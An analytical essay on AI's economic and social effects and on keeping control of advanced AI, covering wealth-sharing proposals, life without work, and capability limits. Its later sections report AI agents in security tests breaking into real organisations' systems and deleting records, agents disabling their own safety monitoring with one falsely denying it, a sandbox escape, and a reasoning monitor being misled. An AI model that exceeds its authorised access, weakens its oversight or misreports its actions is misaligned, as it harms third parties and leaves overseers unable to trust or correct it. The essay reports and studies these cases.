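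The heads of AI companies have proposed several ways to share the money AI makes. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced a paper in April to start a conversation. The paper proposes shifting taxes from wages to company profits, capital gains and automated labour, and creating a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI's growth. AI companies would provide some of the fund's initial money, and it would invest in them and in other businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants welfare programmes that can respond quickly to upheaval.

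Elon Musk promises more, though in no greater detail. He predicts a "universal high income", meaning that AI and robots will produce so much that everyone can live well without a job. The income would have to come from taxes or from the generosity of the people who own the robots.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants to slow job losses first. He suggests tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If demand for human work fell permanently, he would consider a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. Another option he gives is an investment account for everyone.

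| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would decide | Could people lose it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI) | AI companies in part | The government and the fund's managers | Yes, if a government cut the payments or spent the fund |
| Universal high income (Musk) | Owners of AI and robots, through taxes or gifts | Legislators or the owners | Yes, if either changed their minds |
| Wage insurance (Amodei) | Probably taxpayers | Legislators | Yes, and it helps only people who find another job |
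| Basic income (Amodei) | AI companies or investors, through taxes | Legislators | Yes, by an ordinary vote |
| Investment accounts (Amodei) | Not specified | Legislators, then perhaps each owner | Less easily, but the investments could fail |

Imas worries that people who depend on a government cheque would be at the mercy of whoever won the last election. A fund doesn't remove this danger. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half because the state was short of money. Alaskans could still work, but people without jobs would need the payment more and, if Kulveit is right, would have less power to defend it.

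Accounts that people own are safer, because taking someone's shares is harder than reducing next year's payment. But somebody has to choose the shares, and Patel asks what would happen if Anthropic's shares became worthless while an obscure robotics company took over its business. People could also sell their shares and have nothing left. Trammell and Patel think governments might have to limit how much people can spend, which would protect them but take away some of the independence that ownership was supposed to give them. The best arrangement is probably a mix of cash for people who lose their jobs soon and ownership that builds up over time.

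Critics of OpenAI's paper mostly doubted that the company would fight for its ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed that governments were behind but said that OpenAI had the most at stake in the debate (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*). Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard most of the proposals at Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024, but that a way to carry them out was missing.

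Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher, calling the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind such policies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper improved on earlier ones, but pointed out that a political group whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president had campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In August, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects that would develop or challenge its proposals. The grants contribute to the debate, but they don't commit the company to paying a tax.

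Even if Congress adopted all of these ideas, they would leave out most of the world. A clerk in Nairobi could lose her job to an American AI system and receive nothing from a fund for American citizens. Kenya could tax its companies' use of AI, but it couldn't tax the much larger profits that companies made from AI elsewhere. People like her would need either foreign aid on an unprecedented scale or a share in companies that their government has no power over.

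## Whether people could live well if they were not needed

The clerk in Nairobi could lose her economic relevance but have a secure and generous income, be safe from any takeover, and still have a vote that counts. She may have valued her job only for the wages, which this income would replace. Whether her life would be worse depends on what else the job gave her and whether anyone still needs her for anything.

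### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

Economists worried about this long before computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written at the start of the Depression, Keynes (1930) predicted that people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year, and his prediction was about right. He concluded that once people were free from the struggle for subsistence, humanity's permanent problem would be how to use that freedom "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

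Keynes thought of this age of leisure with dread. He believed people had evolved to struggle for a living, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown when they no longer had to. He thought it had already begun among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and mend but had found nothing more amusing to do. He quoted an old charwoman's epitaph, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others in heaven sing the psalms, and replied that life would be tolerable only for those who did the singing. He thought most people would need some work to be content for ages to come, so he proposed sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

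The hundred years in Keynes's prediction end in 2030, and few people with full-time jobs work close to fifteen hours a week. Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), guesses that people work perhaps 25% less than they did in Keynes's day. They took most of their gains as consumption rather than leisure, and much of that consumption was to keep up with one another. If two billionaires each want the biggest yacht in the world, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Keynes knew that desires of this kind might be insatiable, but he didn't expect them to keep everyone at work.

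Keynes's forecast failed because people chose to work for more money instead of taking more leisure. With superintelligence, they might not have that choice. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, people will gain nothing by working, even if they want more as much as they do now.

### When effort itself loses its point

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines that superintelligence goes well and asks what people would then live for. In the "post-instrumental" condition he describes, nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and treats it as a fairly superficial problem. A society could solve it by building a leisure culture that taught people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. Bostrom told Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, that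 this would mean uprooting the whole school curriculum.

"Deep redundancy" is worse than losing only one's job. A man without a job can still keep fit by swimming, learn Italian and look after his grandson. Under deep redundancy, tiny machines condition his body while he sleeps, and an AI edits his brain so that he wakes up speaking Italian. The AI also looks after his grandson better than he can. Bostrom writes that parents might be "slightly harming" a child whenever they did the parenting themselves. He compares practical necessities, such as earning the rent or brushing one's teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together, and he wonders what would give people's lives a shape without those necessities.

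Deep redundancy could begin before anyone can edit brains, and it could arrive gradually, though Hammerton expects many readers to consider it a low priority because brain editing isn't possible yet. An earpiece that translates well already removes most of the practical reasons to learn Italian, and a patient AI tutor removes one of a father's reasons to help his daughter with her homework. He can still help because they both enjoy it, though he may do it less often.

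### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom offers what he calls "five rings of defence" against futility.

| Source of value | Example | Does it need other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Joy far beyond what people can feel now, without a drug's harms | No |
| Rich experience | Contemplating beauty or understanding a deep truth | No |
| Activity for its own sake | Playing the piano | Sometimes |
| Artificial purpose | Golf, where the rules forbid carrying the ball to the hole | Sometimes |
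| Ties to people and culture | Writing a speech for a sister's wedding | Yes |

The last of these gives people purposes that no machine can fulfil for them. If a bride wants her brother to write the speech himself, a better speech from an AI would not meet her request. Traditions work the same way, since a family that sent robots to its annual reunion would not be keeping the tradition. Bostrom also believes in "quiet values", such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares these values to stars, and the fight against hunger and injustice to the sun, which hides the stars until it sets.

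Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning, so readers can't tell whether the pleasure would make up for the loss. In the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a life is meaningful only if it produces something of value in the world, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough. He develops a theory of meaning in which it could be, but he doesn't defend the theory systematically against its rivals.

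The worry that people can't live well unless they are needed may also be specific to one culture. Many Buddhists, for example, regard attachment to one's goals as a source of suffering. That is a fair warning to Western academics, who tend to be unusually attached to their work. But the monks who gave up striving mostly ate food that other people had worked to grow, so no tradition has tested what happens when everyone gives up striving.

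### Achievement without real stakes

Scott Alexander, who defends handover, is less sure that games could replace work. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he agrees that climbing Everest is still an achievement even if a helicopter could take you to the top, because everyone knows that the helicopter is cheating. But he doubts that sport would stay interesting. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she would lift, the winner would be whoever had missed the fewest sessions. He finds some of Bostrom's other ideas "a little gimmicky", such as having one person pledge to be sad unless another climbs a mountain.

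Alexander most liked a passing suggestion that there could be zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls into a crevasse could really die. But he asks what should happen if she changes her mind at the bottom of the crevasse. If rescuers would come, the danger was never quite real. If they wouldn't, a society that could easily save her would be letting her die to preserve other people's sense of adventure.

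The AI companies' leaders give a simpler answer by pointing to chess. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that chess was more popular than ever, although computers had been beating everyone for years, and that hardly anyone watches two AIs play each other. Amodei says much the same about his bike rides. Chess also weakens Alexander's point about prediction, because weaker players still show up to play even though ratings already indicate roughly how often one player will beat another.

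But chess was always a game, whereas a nurse finds a hard night shift worthwhile because her patients would otherwise be in pain. If machines relieved their pain better than she could, a hospital that let her carry on for her own fulfilment would be letting her patients suffer for it. She could take up chess, but it would not replace what she had lost. The leaders' examples therefore apply only to activities that people value for their own sake. Alexander offers the consolation that most people aren't changing the world now either, and are "just sort of getting by". Most people do live without fame or great discoveries, but a nurse who is only getting by still has patients who need her.

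Mathematics falls in between, since people do it partly for pleasure and partly to find out what nobody knows. It is also the field where AI has overtaken experts most visibly. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the responses came before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

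The answers are about careers, so they don't distinguish mathematicians who fear that no university will hire them from those who no longer see the point of doing mathematics. A secure income would solve the first problem, and many of them might then go on doing mathematics as others play chess, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to be the first person to know that a theorem was true.

### Needing people and wanting them

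The essay *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, which its author calls speculative, argues that AI's most important effects will come from tools that "serve human interests too well", because they will weaken people's dependence on one another. Teslo has a similar worry. She finds almost no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another, and she thinks even their relationships look uncertain.

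Needing help can lead to friendship. Suppose a woman's car won't start, so she asks her neighbour to look at it, and he is pleased to be of use. When he is ill she brings him soup, and after ten years they are close friends. If an AI can send a robot to fix the car, she has no reason to ask him, so they never become friends, and she is unlikely to notice what she has missed.

Needing other people can also trap someone in a relationship. A wife may stay with a cruel husband because she can't pay the rent alone, and a son may visit his father mainly for the inheritance. If nobody needed anybody, the people who stayed together would do so because they wanted to, and some of their relationships would be better. Altman's claim that people care about other people and not much about machines depends on people wanting each other in this way. A grandmother whose grandchildren want her in particular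 would keep her personal relevance even if a machine cooked better and told better stories.

Keeping someone company takes time, though, and people may spend some of that time with machines instead. On average, people can receive only as much attention from others as they give. If people now average four hours a day with friends and family, and two of those hours shift to AI companions, the average person will get half as much human company. Even people who never wanted an AI companion can lose company, because their friends and family have less time for them. Altman may be right that people will continue to value human attention, but they could still receive less of it.

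Bostrom isn't sure this would be bad. He suspects that the preference for human company may be partly a habit of older generations, and he points out that some people are tiresome and some machines could be excellent friends. Pope Leo XIV disagrees. In an encyclical quoted in *What should AI be to us?* (Ford, 2026), he says AI systems do not know "from within" what love, work and friendship mean. That might not matter to someone who only wants a good listener, but a friend is also someone to help, and a lonely man can't help a companion that feels nothing. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, as Bostrom thinks possible, the man might matter to one of them, though a company could have designed it to make him feel that he does.

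### AI and friendship so far

The best evidence on whether AI displaces people comes from an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Few participants used AI as a friend, and 84% used it most often for productivity.

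Those who gave it up for two weeks became less lonely than the others by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small change that would move the 50th loneliest person in a group of 100 to roughly 54th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and they didn't work longer hours. About 8% of their written comments described asking friends, family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, as the woman with the broken car would have done. Those who had used ChatGPT the longest benefited most.

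Their mood and broader well-being did not clearly change. They also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have felt better because they expected to. The difference remained two weeks after the experiment, but nearly 30% of the participants had dropped out by then. The experiment is strong evidence that even ordinary office use of AI crowds out some human contact, but weak evidence that this makes people much worse off. It also can't show what would happen if everyone used AI much more, because the people Zhao and colleagues cut off from their assistants still had friends willing and able to help.

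*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI made them lonely, or something else explains both. One plausible common cause is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which was strongly associated with having no close friendships of any kind.

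About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so for now most companions are an addition to human friends. A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, is a little more worrying. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). This may be because an AI never gossips or gets bored. But a girl who tells her troubles only to an AI gives her friends no chance to learn to comfort her, and she gets less practice at comforting them.

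### People who have already stopped working

Researchers have studied people without work since the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel moved a research team into Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. About three quarters of its 478 families lived on unemployment relief. The villagers had far more free time than before but did less. They borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging, and the men walked more slowly and kept stopping in the street. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job provides a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

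Larger studies also show that unemployment is bad for people. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of those with jobs. The gap isn't just due to troubled people losing their jobs, because studies that followed the same people over time showed that their distress rose when they lost work and fell when they found it again. But the harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that some of it comes from a lack of money. That may also be true of Marienthal, where families were going hungry.

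Shame may explain much of the rest. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) followed unemployed Germans as they reached retirement. They had no job before or after, so their days hardly changed, yet they became markedly more satisfied with their lives once they counted as pensioners. Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt people less when more of those around them were unemployed too. If superintelligence put everyone out of work, nobody would need to feel like a failure for having no job. But in Marienthal, having unemployed neighbours did not save the villagers from apathy, though they were also very poor, and most of Austria still expected men to work.

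Retirement is a more hopeful comparison, though the evidence is mixed. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018), in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?*, compared older Americans just before and after they became eligible for pensions, and concluded that retiring made people more satisfied with their lives and, after a few years, healthier. But Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018), in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, found that deaths among American men rise by about 2% at 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop work. Pensioners, however, can look back on decades of being useful, and many have grandchildren to help with. A woman who knew at 20 that nobody would ever need her work would have sixty years to fill, with no memory of useful work to draw on.

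Lottery winners offer some evidence of how people live with wealth they didn't earn. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Big winners were more satisfied with their lives than players who had won little, and the effect lasted for more than a decade, though $100,000 raised satisfaction by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The effects on happiness and mental health were even smaller. These results contradict the folklore that winning money ruins people. But most winners kept working, and related research by the same group found that winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so the study can't show how people fare without work.

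OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, tested something closer to a basic income. It gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that those who got more money worked about 1.3 hours less a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. A companion study found less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these improvements had disappeared by the second. The payments were too small and too brief to replace a career, and recipients knew they would need their wages again when the payments ended.

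In all these cases, the people without work lived in a society that ran on other people's work. Pensioners had doctors who were proud of their jobs, and lottery winners could volunteer at a shelter that needed them. The evidence makes it fairly likely that people can live well without a job if they have money, respect and something to do. This covers what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, but none of the studies examined anything close to deep redundancy, in which the shelter wouldn't need volunteers either.

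### Leaving some things undone

People could try to stay useful by keeping machines out of some parts of their lives. Parents might look after their own children even if an AI would do it slightly better, and a town might run its own choir, football league and volunteer kitchen. Developers could also build AI that needs people to do part of the work. But if a machine could do that part better, the need would be artificial, like a golfer's need to hit the ball rather than carry it to the hole. Reserving work for people in this way would hardly matter in a choir, but it could kill patients in a hospital.

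A person also can't preserve this kind of mutual need alone. The woman with the broken car can decide to ask her neighbour for help, but if he never has to ask anyone for anything, he may find the request odd, and he may have forgotten how to fix a car. Neighbours who wanted to go on needing one another would have to agree to it, and keep to the agreement even though an easier way was always available.

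## Whether people can keep control of systems smarter than themselves

An agreement to keep machines out of a nursery or a choir works only if people can enforce it. AI systems have to do what people intend, and a company, court or government has to be able to stop or redirect them when they don't, or when people change their minds.

A system can be aligned but not controllable, or the reverse. An email assistant that ignores instructions is badly aligned, but its owner can delete it. A system that runs a city's water supply may do exactly what its engineers ask, but the council can't switch it off if nobody remembers how to work the pumps by hand. OpenAI made a similar point in a November post, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. The company wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if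 it is vastly beyond people's understanding.

Altman also asks, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), whose values an AI should be aligned to if different parts of humanity disagree. People now settle such disagreements through elections, courts and treaties, so even if every AI system obeyed its owner, they would still need institutions that could redirect AI.

### When AI systems build their successors

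Recursive self-improvement makes both kinds of control harder. If an AI system with a hidden fault helps to build the next one, the next one may inherit the fault, and researchers who didn't do the work themselves are less likely to notice it. Recursive self-improvement also leaves companies and governments less time to react.

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the leading AI companies are deliberately heading toward a loss of control. She describes a near future in which researchers mostly read reports by AI agents about experiments that other agents ran, and the next report arrives before anyone has finished the last. She thinks there aren't enough people to monitor so many agents. For example, 200 researchers who can each check 25 reports a week could check half the reports if the agents wrote 10,000 a week, but only one in 200 if they wrote a million.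 Other AI systems could check the rest, but then people would be relying on the kind of system they were trying to check.

Piper imagines two years of work taking two weeks, 52 times the normal speed. A law that took a year to pass would then come into force after the equivalent of 52 years of research. Research has not yet sped up that much, and METR estimated that clearly defined tasks at Anthropic were progressing at 1.9 times the historical rate. But AI companies are investing heavily in automation. According to Piper, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

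OpenAI's stated reason for automating research is that it will yield models that "directly enhance human welfare". Altman and Pachocki also think people need AI's help to solve alignment quickly. But Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in September, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026), and Piper quotes him as saying that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. He therefore expects people to find it harder to understand the research that OpenAI hopes will help make AI safe.

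Piper's title claims more than her evidence supports. The companies plan to automate research, and she expects this to lead to a loss of control. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that people "still set our research priorities" and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Piper's better point is that those decisions would depend on what AI systems had reported. A head of research who can stop any project may still approve a dangerous one if the report she relies on is wrong.

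### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of AI systems going beyond what their makers intended. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

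All four incidents happened during security exercises in which a model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which an outside partner had built, was connected by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

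At first Anthropic thought these were mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it instead blamed two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task.

Anthropic's researchers supported this explanation by re-running Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that its targets were real. The model was more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had made an honest mistake about where it was, the clearer signs should have stopped it. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the outputs that Mythos 5 had seen, one at a time and without the earlier context. Those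 copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

The three incidents from the first review involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of the other runs probably didn't give the models a similar opportunity, so the low rate is not very reassuring. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. This suggests that the break-ins were rare mainly because the models were seldom in that situation.

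The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. They stuck to their assigned tasks, worked alone and did not try to hide what they did. The incidents are therefore good evidence that capable models can be dangerously careless, but they give little support to MIRI's fear that such models will try to take power.

Anthropic's findings about its own oversight are more worrying. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. When it later tried several monitors on the incidents, those that block actions in real time caught them reliably. But a newer kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed Mythos 5 because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and METR is now investigating the incidents independently.

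OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many cases went unnoticed. In June an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

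Another OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls this more a failure of containment than a new kind of attacker, and thinks ordinary security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic likewise says its own incidents would probably not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But people want agents that can use their email, databases and bank accounts, and no one can isolate an agent like that. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there too.

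### Evidence that alignment can improve

AI systems have also helped to make other AI systems behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This directly supports the companies' claim, previously based mostly on hope, that AI can help with alignment.

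The word "well-characterized" in the title is an important limit. Researchers could already measure each of the ten failures, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again. An automated researcher would have had no score to improve for what Mythos 5 did, because Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the rules.

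Model size also matters. A small model may be unable to recognise a test or mislead a monitor, so stopping it from deceiving people doesn't show that the same method would work on a model that can do both. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Altman told an interviewer that he gets nervous when he hears rumours that people think they have solved alignment well enough because their model is "a nice guy".

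Anthropic's newer models provide some evidence from larger systems. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test held out from that training. But the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. The 30% rate could therefore overstate how often they would attack a real target, or understate it if they convinced themselves that a real target was simulated too.

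Companies have also shown that they can hold back their own models. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

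OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so shelving the earlier model delayed the company by only weeks. It is less clear whether a company would hold back a model if the repair took three years and a rival was about to overtake it. The decision also depended on the tests catching the fault, and Anthropic's tests had raised no alarm about Mythos 5.

### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

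If developers can't be sure that a much smarter system is safe, they could refuse to build it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

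Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next piece, which may be a word or part of one. If *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

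perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three pieces of text that turn out to be right. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if each piece had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers call the logarithm of perplexity "pretraining loss". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

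Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. He published OpenAI's perplexity scores even though they show competitors where the company stands. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anyone enforcing a limit on AI would need to detect a sudden acceleration like this. However, OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it.

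The same scores also show the main weakness of the idea. Mowshowitz points out that they hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the later model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress, because it came after pretraining, mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

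Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the data but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to his figures, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 for overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

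Kaplan's second objection is that a company could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. His third is that a limit meant to keep people in control would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. He suggests also tracking how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

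Perplexity also doesn't measure a model's ability relative to a person's, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A company choosing a limit would therefore be guessing which abilities lay just below it. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into pieces differently, and longer pieces are harder to predict.

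OpenAI didn't propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, although a treaty or a law could add them. OpenAI says that it did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, at some disadvantage to itself, after an agent escaped its sandbox.

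Even a precise limit could fail at the first threshold, because somebody would have to decide whether people could still monitor the models, and a company might sincerely but wrongly believe that they could. For example, a team that relied on Anthropic's reasoning monitor would have had no reason to think anything was wrong with Mythos 5.

### Slowing the loop

Amodei would rather slow recursive self-improvement than limit how capable AI can become. His first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments,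 outside testing and the evaluators proposed in the first essay, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later models. Anthropic will try a voluntary 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

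In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates by forecasters at the AI Futures Project of what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
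| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week delay can shrink to two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. A training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Anthropic has warned that companies under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is a large commercial sacrifice, but one company's delay doesn't necessarily give the world much more time.

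A shorter wait can have a larger effect because it is repeated with each generation of models. If each generation takes 60 days to build the next, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 23% longer. If it takes ten days, the same wait more than doubles the cycle. Waiting periods therefore slow progress most when it is fastest, which is also when people most need the time.

Lifland's estimates are uncertain, and those for the 60- to 90-day wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by making many improvements, each too small to count. The rule would also do little if rival companies or countries ignored it.

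The larger disagreement is about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks safety would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal, and to resume only if China seems determined to race regardless.

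Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts but doesn't argue that careful work would be enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Nobody has been able to test whether they would be enough for superintelligence, and Anthropic, which takes safety seriously, still overlooked a break-in for seven months.

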